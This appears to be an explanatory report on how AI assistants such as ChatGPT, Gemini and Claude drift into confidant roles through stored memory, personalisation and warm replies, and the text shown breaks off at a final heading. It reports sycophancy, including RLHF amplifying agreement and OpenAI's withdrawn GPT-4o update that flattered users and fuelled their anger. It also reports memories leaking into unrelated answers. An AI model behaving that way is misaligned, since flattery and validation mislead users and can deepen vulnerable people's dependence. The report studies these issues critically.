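# How general-purpose AI assistants become confidants through memory, personalisation and human-like replies

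## What it means for an assistant to become a confidant

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that companies offer for any task, from homework to coding. Some people who start using one for such tasks later tell it their private worries too, and some come to rely on it for comfort. Researchers offer two explanations for this change. One is the product itself, in particular its memory, its personalisation (adapting replies to a particular user) and its human-like manner. The other is that these people may have needed someone to talk to long before they opened the app.

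In an invented case, a sixteen-year-old asks an assistant in September how to factor a quadratic, and for two weeks she asks only about algebra. The night before a test, she asks about simultaneous equations and adds that she is going to fail. The assistant solves the equations and includes a kind line about exam nerves. The next evening she starts by talking about her nerves. A few weeks later she types at midnight that her parents are shouting again, and the assistant, drawing on a stored note about her exams, asks whether she can revise through the noise. By the end of October she opens the app most nights, usually for something other than algebra.

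### Assistants, companions and confidants

The student is using a general-purpose assistant. A companion product, by contrast, is a chatbot sold mainly as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes companions as systems meant to sustain a social relationship, so that people come to trust the system itself and grow attached to it.

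Companions and assistants differ more in purpose than in mechanisms. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of four open-source companions and four open-source assistants, classified by the purpose stated in each project's documentation. Both groups used the same mechanisms for memory and for contacting the user unprompted. The companions more often stored the model's guesses about the user and the relationship, while the assistants used memory to track tasks. The researchers did not run the programs, and the code of commercial products is closed, so the comparison covers the designs of these eight projects and not the behaviour of ChatGPT or Replika.

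A confidant is someone to whom a person regularly brings private feelings and problems, and people often confide in those they are not close to. The standard sociological survey question asks people to name those with whom they have discussed important matters in the last six months, and for decades sociologists treated the answers as a list of each person's closest ties. *Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small, 2013) reports a survey of 2,000 people in which 45% of those named, including doctors, co-workers and spiritual leaders, were not people the respondents considered important to them. Respondents had turned to some listeners because they knew about the subject, and to others because they happened to be there when the matter came up, which Small calls "opportune mobilization". *How do we decide whom to rely on?* (Oxford University Press, 2017), an interview with Small about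 a later book, adds hairdressers, bartenders and the stranger in the next aeroplane seat.

Both reasons apply well to an assistant, which has something to offer on most subjects and is already open on the user's screen. People can therefore confide in it without loving it or mistaking it for a person. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 heavy users of ChatGPT. Thirteen treated it mainly as a productivity tool, but about a third also used it for emotional support. One father began by asking medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and ended up confiding in it about the strain.

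### What a chatbot needs in order to reply

An assistant's replies come from a trained model, a very large set of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The model builds a reply by repeating this prediction many times. It works only from the text in its context window, some of which the user can't see. The company places hidden instructions at the top, which set the assistant's name, tone and rules. The conversation so far and any stored facts that the product adds come after these instructions.

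For each new message, the software combines the instructions, the stored facts and the conversation so far, and the model processes all of it again. The model keeps nothing after it replies. Within a conversation, the assistant seems to remember because the transcript is still in its context window. A new conversation starts without that transcript, so the model has no information about the student or her parents unless the product supplies it. A company may train later models on old chats, but that does not provide a dependable record of one person's life. Products supply the information in several ways, from short lists of facts to searches of past chats.

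So when an assistant starts to treat somebody differently, the cause must be what the person writes, what the product has stored, or a change the company has made to the model or its instructions.

### What can drift, and how fast

Drift is the change over time from using an assistant for tasks to treating it as a confidant. It includes changes in what the person asks for, how the model behaves, and whether the person sees it as a tool or something like a friend. In the student's case these changes happen together, but they don't have to.

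People can start turning to an assistant for emotional support before they realise that their use of it has changed. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose assistants in this way. Most had started with work, school or other practical tasks, and many did not notice the shift as it happened. One noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

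An assistant can also become more human-like without a matching change in how users treat it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had obtained them under European data-protection law. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the share of exchanges in which ChatGPT used human-like language rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share in which users treated it as human-like stayed between 20% and 30%. The measure is crude, because an AI model did the labelling and counted an "I" in a reply or a "please" in a request as a sign of human-likeness, but the gap between ChatGPT and its users is still wide.

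How people regard a chatbot can differ from what they say they use it for. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that 53% of people who gave entertainment as their main purpose described the chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". People can also feel warmly towards a chatbot without believing that it is a person. Namvarpour and colleagues read Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers, and found guilt and grief over companion chatbots among people who knew they were talking to software.

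The speed of the drift matters as much as its direction, because drift can happen within one conversation, over weeks of use, or from one generation of models to the next. Evidence about one of these time scales is weak evidence about the others.

The topic alone can shift a model away from its usual assistant character within a single conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity on a scale that runs from that character to ones quite unlike it. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like talk and in philosophical talk about AI, even though nobody had tried to trick them. Another AI model played the user in these conversations, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what people usually encounter. Still, they suggest that a person who starts talking about their feelings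 may find the assistant behaving differently within the same conversation.

An assistant can also become less of a confidant over several weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and found that the model increasingly set limits and referred people to outside help. Setting limits accounted for 55% of the rise in such responses and referrals for 37%. The trend remained after controlling for users' emotional states. Users also back away, as did one participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) who used a therapy chat daily for six months and then no longer needed it, while another created a character for help with a new healthcare job and came to call it a friend.

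A new model can change how an assistant behaves even if the person using it does nothing differently. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues gathered, the share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% to nearly 70% in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Most of their use remained practical, with companion-like exchanges growing on average from 5.7% of a participant's total to 9.1%.

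### Selection and influence

It is hard to tell whether the assistant changed what the student wanted or she already wanted it. Social scientists have long had the same problem when studying friends. As *Social Comparison Effects on Academic Self-Concepts* describes, school friends resemble each other, but a single survey cannot show whether they chose each other because they were alike (selection) or grew alike afterwards (influence). Telling the two apart requires data collected over time.

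With assistants, selection means that people in need seek out the tool. On this account, the shouting at home would have led the student to confide in a diary, a forum or a cousin if the assistant had not been closer to hand. Influence means that the assistant changes what people seek. On this second account, a kind answer to a stray remark encouraged the student to make another, and the stored note made that easier. With a blunter program, the student would have talked only about algebra.

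| Kind of evidence | If selection explains drift | If influence explains drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up confiding | People who were lonelier, more distressed or shorter of support before they began | People who looked much like other users at the start |
| Order of events | The trouble comes first, then the personal use | Use comes first, then the change in whom people turn to |
| Researchers give some users, at random, a warmer or better-remembering version | Little difference in confiding | More confiding in that group |
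| The company changes the product | Little change in what people bring to it | A shift among many users at once, with no matching change in their lives |

Interviews rarely settle whether people confide in an assistant because of its design or because of their circumstances. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study described design features that kept them coming back, such as constant validation, but also therapy they could not afford, waiting lists and moves that had cut them off from friends. The study recruited only people who already used a chatbot for emotional support at least weekly, so it cannot show how many others with the same troubles used the same apps only for practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

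Studies that follow people over time give better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and tested both directions. Feeling less socially connected predicted more social use of chatbots later, which fits selection. More use also predicted more loneliness later, which fits influence, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On the broader and more stable measure of connection, use predicted no significant decline. The results on that measure favour selection, though the researchers call their analyses exploratory.

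*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it, even after adjusting for their initial levels of both. Early disclosure did not predict heavier use later. This pattern would be expected if heavy use led people to confide, but it is not proof, because an unmeasured need could drive both, and these people had already chosen a companion product.

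*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that general-purpose assistants influence their users. It argues that emotional support often arises by accident in the middle of a task, as when someone who wants help with a tense email starts to vent about the colleague, and that a good experience then changes whom the person turns to next time. It cites a trial in which people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics, which suggests that task use alone does not shift people's preferences and that the shift follows once the talk turns personal. Because the researchers chose the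 topics, the trial could not show what makes conversations turn personal in ordinary life.

Selection and influence may also reinforce each other. *The Cyclic Value-Context Reinforcement Model of Problematic Internet Use* summarises an older theory, the communication scholar Michael Slater's "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose media that suit their situation and attitudes, the media strengthen those attitudes, and the strengthened attitudes shape the next choice. A lonely student who finds comfort in an assistant and then rings her friends less would be in such a spiral.

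An assistant is available at any hour, and talking to it carries little of the social risk of talking to a person. Shi and colleagues point out that friends may be asleep or busy when trouble comes, and that confiding in them risks embarrassment or becoming a burden. Someone in need will pick the listener who is free, which is selection. Someone with no particular need will find that a passing complaint is easy to make and gets a warm answer, which is how influence would begin. So when users praise an assistant for always being there, as they very often do, their praise fits both explanations. It is also weak evidence about the role of memory or manner, since a chatbot with no memory or charm would be just as available.

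### From ELIZA to assistants with memory

People confided in computers long before computers could understand what they typed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in users' sentences and reflecting their words back to them. Weizenbaum saw people credit it with human qualities, which troubled him enough that he wrote a book, published in 1976, about what should never be left to machines. Commercial companions came much later. Replika, launched in 2017, was marketed on the relationship it offered, and users could name their chatbot and choose whether it was a friend or a romantic partner. According to Manoli and colleagues, it grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, with a surge during the isolation of the Covid-19 pandemic.

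ChatGPT was released in 2022 as a tool for tasks and had 100 million users within two months, so many people gained a possible confidant without looking for one. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company temporarily brought it back and worked to make its successor warmer. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks better memory now matters more than better reasoning. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had themselves added memory files, timers that activate the model while they are away, or other tools to general-purpose models. Six had never programmed before, and nine described the result as a romantic partner.

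## How assistants remember and adapt to a user

An assistant's memory is stored outside the model. A user who feels that ChatGPT has got to know them is using the same model as everyone else, with some text about them added before the conversation.

### From a remark to a stored line

An assistant remembers a user when its software saves facts from conversations and gives them to the model later. The software can pick out a fact during the chat, such as when a user asks the assistant to remember a trip in July, or later, when a background program reads through finished conversations. It stores the fact as a short statement linked to the user's account. When a new conversation begins, the software fetches the whole list, searches for entries that match the new message, or uses a summary prepared earlier. It adds the result to the context window, usually beside the company's hidden instructions,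 before the model writes its reply.

In the simplest design, the software adds all of a user's stored memories to every new question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this in *PersistBench* as p = [M ‖ q], where p is the prompt the model receives, M is the stored memories, q is the question, and ‖ means joining text end to end. A question about algebra therefore arrives with the same memories as a question about a friend. Hidden instructions that users have extracted from commercial assistants suggest that the products usually worked this way. ChatGPT has since become more selective and looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the reply, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (late October 2026).

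### Saved facts, searches, summaries and instructions

ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of saved facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* likens the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The saved facts also went out of date because nothing revised them.

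A second method is to keep old chats and search them. Claude does this on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When a user asks what they discussed last week, the software finds matching passages and adds them to the context window. The search appears on screen as a step in the conversation.

Other systems write a memory profile and keep revising it. An earlier version of Claude's memory rebuilt its summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project. Claude now writes short files on separate topics during the chat instead, and a change can take effect in the next conversation. OpenAI uses a background process it calls "dreaming", which draws on many chats at once to update what it has stored. For example, it can change a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into a note about a past one.

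Users can also write and save details about themselves and how they want the assistant to answer, using ChatGPT's custom instructions or Gemini's equivalent.

| Method | What the software keeps | What reaches the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short separate statements | Some or all of the list | Misses what nobody flagged, and goes out of date |
| Search over past chats | The chats themselves | Passages that match the new message | A matching passage may contain unrelated remarks |
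| Rolling summary | A profile that the software rewrites | The profile, or relevant parts of it | The software decides what mattered |
| User-written instructions | The user's own words | Normally the whole text | Changes only when the user edits it |

Personality settings change the assistant's manner but not its information about the user. In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT several ready-made personalities, including a supportive one called Listener and a blunt one called Robot. Choosing one has much the same effect as writing an instruction about tone. It also affects how the assistant uses its memories. If it has stored that a user is nervous about exams, it might open with sympathy when set to a warm personality and not mention the nerves when set to a terse one. Memory can also change the tone without a personality setting. Claude, for instance, stores a user's communication preferences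 along with facts about their work.

### Six weeks of homework in five lines

Suppose the sixteen-year-old who began with quadratics in September has 30 sessions over six weeks, five a week. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 tokens of English are roughly 75 words. If each session has 12 exchanges, with 40 tokens in her message and 260 in the reply, it contains 3,600 tokens. The six weeks total 108,000 tokens, or about 81,000 words, the length of a novel. She wrote 14,400 of those tokens.

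A memory profile drawn from all this might read:

- Aged 16, maths exam in November.
- Likes to try the last step herself.
- Mixes up signs in simultaneous equations.
- Gets very nervous before tests.
- Parents argue in the evenings, which makes revising hard.

These five lines take up about 50 tokens, roughly one for every 2,000 in the transcripts. Most of the sessions were about maths, but two of the lines are about her feelings and her family. That would be a sensible choice for a summary meant to be useful later, because the arguments at home will probably continue, while she may never ask about a particular quadratic again.

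Now she asks the assistant to solve 2x + y = 11 and x − y = 1. Without memory, the context window might hold 1,500 tokens of hidden instructions and her 25-token question. The assistant adds the two equations to get 3x = 12, then gives x = 4 and y = 3. With memory, the model has about 3% more text. The assistant still adds the equations, but it explains why the y terms cancel, because she tends to make sign errors, and leaves her to find y. It may also ask whether the house is quieter tonight.

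The first three lines of the profile improved the maths help, but the last line led the assistant to mention her parents in answer to an unrelated question. Searching her old chats would not reliably have prevented this, because the passage that best matches a question on simultaneous equations could well be the one in which she also wrote, the night before her test, that she was going to fail.

OpenAI published a similar comparison, using a request for help with the free days after a work trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a standard tour of the sights. With memory, it planned around wildlife photography, required a hotel with strong air conditioning, and steered the traveller away from food stalls on the first night because of a dislike of "cramped solo seating". The second plan is more useful, and it takes account of how the traveller sleeps and feels about eating alone,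 though the traveller had mentioned neither in the request.

### From a limited test to a standard feature

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users by that September, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version that June. In June 2026 OpenAI released a rebuilt memory system, first to paying users in the United States. It had cut the computing the system needed to about a fifth and planned to bring it to free users within weeks.

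Gemini followed a year later, in February 2025, when Citron (2025) announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* that the paid version could recall earlier chats. That August, Google introduced a setting, on by default, that lets Gemini learn a user's preferences from past conversations (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). Free users around the world began to get it in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026).

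Google also lets adults connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, their search history and YouTube through an option called Personal Intelligence. It advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a tool that imports memories from rival assistants, including details such as a sibling's name, so that new users do not have to start over.

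Claude became able to recall past chats in August 2025, and its memory reached the free plan in 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. Its memory has since become less work-related. Anthropic says the older version focused on a user's role, projects and preferences at work, while the current one also includes "the people and places in your work and life". Other leading assistants, including Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, gained memory in the first half of 2025.

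By late 2026 the three main assistants gave users fairly similar controls, though the effects of deletion differed somewhat. The table draws on the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic and on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | On unless the user opts out, with regional differences | On by default where Google has introduced it | On by default for individual accounts |
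| What users can see | A summary that may leave things out, and sources under some replies | A memory summary | Every stored topic, in full |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A saved memory from that chat can remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies | Memories from that chat remain until the user deletes them |
| Chats that leave no memory | Temporary chats | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |

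The differences are larger for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, when a parent links a teenager's account to their own, ChatGPT uses saved memories by default in most places where the feature is available, and the parent can switch this off. The parent cannot read the chats. Google restricts Personal Intelligence to adults, and an older help page, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, also excluded under-18s from saved facts. Anthropic's terms have required Claude users to be 18 or over.

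The companies also handle sensitive subjects differently. When it first tested memory, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked it to. It now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Google warns that, with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalise its replies. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists health, race, religion, politics and gender identity among the sensitive subjects that Claude does not store unless the user opts in. Users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves such information.

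Even the strictest of these policies might not cover the student. Her parents' arguments are not on Anthropic's list, though it includes "similar areas", and they fit easily into the category of people and places in her life. Nerves before a test could count as health or as a study habit. Categories borrowed from privacy law cover a diagnosis more reliably than they cover the ordinary troubles people tell a confidant.

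### Personal details in task conversations

Companies present memory as a way to avoid repetition, and it does save a vegetarian from restating their diet each time they ask for recipes. But the software draws on the same profile in every kind of conversation, so a user's complaint about a colleague on Monday can affect the help they get with a spreadsheet on Thursday. The complaint may be relevant if the colleague will read the spreadsheet, so a rule that blocked personal facts from work tasks would also exclude some useful context.

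Users can keep subjects apart by opening a temporary chat or setting up a project whose memory stays separate. These tools suit people who know beforehand that a conversation will be personal. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed did not notice their use becoming personal until it already had, and the student did not plan to mention her parents when she opened the app at midnight. Conversations that turn personal are usually already taking place in the ordinary account with memory on.

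Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well models keep subjects apart when given all the memories at once. In each of 200 test cases, they gave a model 4 to 16 memories and a question to which some of those memories were irrelevant. Another AI model scored the reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of the memories, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%. In some of the worst leaks, models used a person's education and formative experiences in answers about health. The benchmark also tests whether stored beliefs make a model too agreeable.

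The researchers built the test by running an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then keeping the most effective ones. The 53% therefore doesn't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. The models also date from around the end of 2025. The result does establish that using remembered facts when they are needed is a different ability from leaving them out when they are irrelevant. The researchers included 100 cases in which a good answer needed the memories, and models' success on these was only weakly related to their success at keeping subjects apart. GPT-5.2 leaked least, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories.

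According to AfroTech, Google has warned that its Personal Intelligence product may "over-personalize" by connecting unrelated information, and has asked users to give such replies a thumbs-down.

A memory system for companion products shows what a designer might do if emotional carry-over were the aim. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe software that summarises each session and then decides whether to keep the summary for the long term. It does so if the session's importance score is at least 0.5 or if the session contained an emotional peak. An upsetting conversation can therefore survive with a score that would rule out an algebra lesson. When the user writes again, the software ranks its memories by this formula:

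score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.30 × strength + 0.35 × importance

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the new message. Strength depends on the memory's age, how often the system has used it, its importance and the emotion recorded with it. Suppose the student asked such a system an algebra question. Using invented values, the memory of an earlier algebra lesson might have a similarity of 0.9, a strength of 0.4 and an importance of 0.3, for a score of 0.54. The memory of her parents shouting might have a similarity of 0.3 but a strength and importance of 0.9 each, for a higher score of 0.69.

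An AI judge rated replies written with this system 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence than replies from models given the full transcript. The company behind the system ran the test, and no users took part. Still, the result suggests that a short, selected record can make a model seem more attentive than a full transcript does. The leading assistants are closed-source, so outsiders cannot tell whether those assistants weight emotion in a similar way.

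### When to bring something up

Users may not welcome a reminder of something an assistant has remembered accurately. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another ordered an iced drink and was reminded to avoid cold ones. The same people enjoyed being remembered when it came up naturally, as when a companion asked whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet.

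The interviewee whose habits were closest to an assistant user's relied on two general chatbots, Doubao and DeepSeek, for venting, advice and tasks. They had deliberately opened a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem brought into it. They wanted the system to ask before using a memory, but they also complained about having to supply the same instructions and materials again during an image-making task. It would be hard to satisfy all these wishes with a single on/off switch for memory.

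Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write instructions for models. Before using a stored fact, the model should check whether it is still true, whether the user has set limits on it, whether it adds anything, whether the moment justifies raising it, and how far its use should extend. The model then ignores the fact, uses it without saying so, mentions it, or asks first. When the student asks about her two equations, her parents' arguments add nothing to the answer, so the model should ignore them. If she wrote that she couldn't concentrate, the model might suggest a shorter exercise without giving the reason. If she wrote that it was happening again, the model would have grounds to mention the arguments.

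The researchers tested the procedure on 80 scenarios with five models, comparing replies written with and without it. Two AI judges preferred the replies that used it, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but nobody has yet shown that users do too. The advantage was clear for three of the models but not for GPT or Claude, and the judges' scores varied with the model family that wrote the reply.

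OpenAI's published goals for ChatGPT's memory put more weight on recalling details than on holding them back. The company wants ChatGPT to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current as time passes. Only one of its examples involves holding something back, and there the user has to ask ChatGPT not to bring up someone called Stan again. A model could do well on all three goals and still ask about a student's parents in the middle of a maths problem.

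### Forgetting

Assistants have become better at noticing when a fact is out of date. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that in OpenAI's tests, long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. By the first measure, ChatGPT still gets about a quarter of cases wrong. An outdated fact can lead an assistant to suggest a restaurant in the wrong city or, more hurtfully, to ask about a relationship that has ended.

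Making an assistant forget something takes some effort. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to raise a subject but doesn't delete the information. OpenAI tells users who want it deleted to remove both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then clear it from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The student would have to find every late-night conversation where she had mentioned her parents. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 more days.

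## Why assistants reply like people and why people respond

A stored note can remind an assistant that a student's parents argue in the evenings, but the assistant asks about them kindly because of how its model was trained. The software could instead repeat the note as flatly as a calendar shows an appointment. Whether the kindness leads anyone to confide depends on how people respond to kind words from a machine.

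### Human-like from the start

Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. To predict the next line of a quarrel in a novel, or of a consoling reply on a forum, it has to pick up how people quarrel and console. After pretraining alone, developers can get a rough assistant by giving the model a script in which a user asks a question and a character called the Assistant answers, and having the model write the Assistant's lines. The second stage, post-training, adjusts how that character behaves.

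Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that post-training refines the assistant's character without changing its basic nature. The company trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, but also writes that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Claude once told Anthropic staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, a reply that a developer is unlikely to have aimed for. Anthropic is less sure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains, and whether it will still hold as companies do more post-training.

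Assistants are rarely curt, even though many people in the training text are. This is partly because of how developers collect and use ratings.

### Two answers to a worried student

In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices by scoring replies. The developers then train the assistant to write high-scoring replies more often.

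Suppose the student writes, the night before her test, that she is going to fail and that her teacher marks her down out of spite. One possible reply shows her that she lost most of her marks to sign errors and gives her two problems to practise. Another says that the teacher sounds unfair and that she has a lot to cope with, then asks what is worrying her most. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the sympathetic reply, the standard formula sets the gap between the two scores at:

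ln(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.41

Idealised training multiplies the odds of the sympathetic reply by e^(β × gap), where β is how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. If β is 4 and the model at first wrote the two replies equally often, the odds become about 5 to 1, so the assistant writes the sympathetic reply 84% of the time. With 55 votes it does so 69% of the time, with 50 votes nothing changes, and with 45 votes the share falls to 31%. A few raters can therefore decide which reply the assistant favours, and training makes that preference stronger than the raters' narrow majority.

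A vote doesn't record why the rater preferred a reply. The sympathetic reply also agreed with the student about her teacher and ended with a question, so a rater who liked only its tone helped to reward the agreement and the question too. The rater also doesn't see the hour of conversation that the question might start.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out this mathematics for sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a user's false belief. They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. On 30 to 40% of these questions, the reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. With more replies to choose from, the chosen reply agreed with the user more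 often on the questions where agreement scored higher and less often on the rest, so ratings can also push a model towards correcting people.

It is less clear how strongly human raters favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, which has its own assistant, examined three public collections of human ratings. In all three, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. An exception relevant to confiding came from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing answers. The margin there was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or other people, which would include a false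 accusation against a teacher. In a collection built to represent varied values across five countries, raters chose the less agreeable reply to such claims slightly more often.

Developers also have AI models rate replies against written criteria. When the Meta team had a model write criteria for supportiveness, some of the criteria rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The team picked 20 sets of criteria that seemed likely to favour agreement and trained a small model on them. The resulting versions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite criteria. The effect is modest, but it came from values such as empathy and social harmony, which few developers would think to guard against.

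### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began restoring an earlier version three days later. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused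 too much on short-term feedback.

Someone who presses a thumbs-up button is usually rating a reply to their own message. Shapira and colleagues suspect that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by strangers, because people favour answers that match what they already believe. OpenAI also singled out user feedback as likely to have amplified the problem.

OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

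Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. It later wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier, and that it would make such use a larger part of its safety work.

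This is good evidence that a company can accidentally make an assistant more ingratiating. It is little help in judging whether people then confide more, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI's two accounts of it do not cover what users talked about during that time.

### Choices and by-products

Other parts of an assistant's manner are deliberate. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour and policy at OpenAI, described the aim as "warmth without selfhood". If someone asks ChatGPT how it is, it may reply that it is doing well, because this is ordinary small talk and constant reminders that it is software are tiresome. OpenAI did not want it to have a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, which Jang thought would invite unhealthy dependence. Jang said ChatGPT also had unintended habits of apologising too often and denying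 outright that it was conscious, although OpenAI wanted it to discuss the question openly.

Sources disagree about whether designers can make assistants warm without making them flatter users. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that warmth and flattery come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. These positions are compatible, because training only for warmth may also produce flattery that a developer may be able to remove by testing for it, while keeping the warmth.

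Differences between companies' models suggest that company decisions affect how assistants reply. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four general-purpose models with 368 emotionally loaded prompts. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries, but models from different companies were careful about different things. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, in which an AI model played a user who grew steadily more attached over as many as 12 exchanges. One simulated user was a computer science student who began with a question about homework. Two models from the same company usually behaved alike, while models from different companies differed more. *CoMPASS* attributes this to company decisions such as post-training, but with only two models per company, shared pretraining data could also explain the pattern.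 The two AI judges that scored the conversations ranked the models in the same order, though they often disagreed about how much the growing attachment had changed a model's replies.

Singh and colleagues also describe how such conversations escalate. The user says something slightly more intimate than before, the model accepts it, and that level of intimacy becomes the starting point for the next message. They cite an earlier benchmark of 14 human-like behaviours. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so someone who rated only opening replies would miss much of this behaviour. One such behaviour also made another more likely in the following reply.

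### What a voice adds

Speech carries intonation, accent and emotion, which listeners automatically take as signs of who is speaking and what they intend. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that synthetic speech therefore gives a stronger impression of a person than text does, even to people who know it is artificial. OpenAI saw early signs of this in 2024, when some people testing GPT-4o before its release used phrases such as "This is our last day together", according to the *GPT-4o system card*. The company also warned that a system that does tasks for people and remembers key details about them could lead to over-reliance.

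A more human voice does not always have more influence. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people tried to diagnose themselves with help from an AI that spoke in either a human-like or a machine-like voice. They rated the two voices very differently, but the AI changed their diagnoses and their confidence by about the same amount with both. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week trial in which speaking to a chatbot instead of typing made no significant difference to loneliness or to socialising with other people. Neither study's reported results cover how much people confide, so people might still reveal more when speaking than when typing.

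### Social rules and felt closeness

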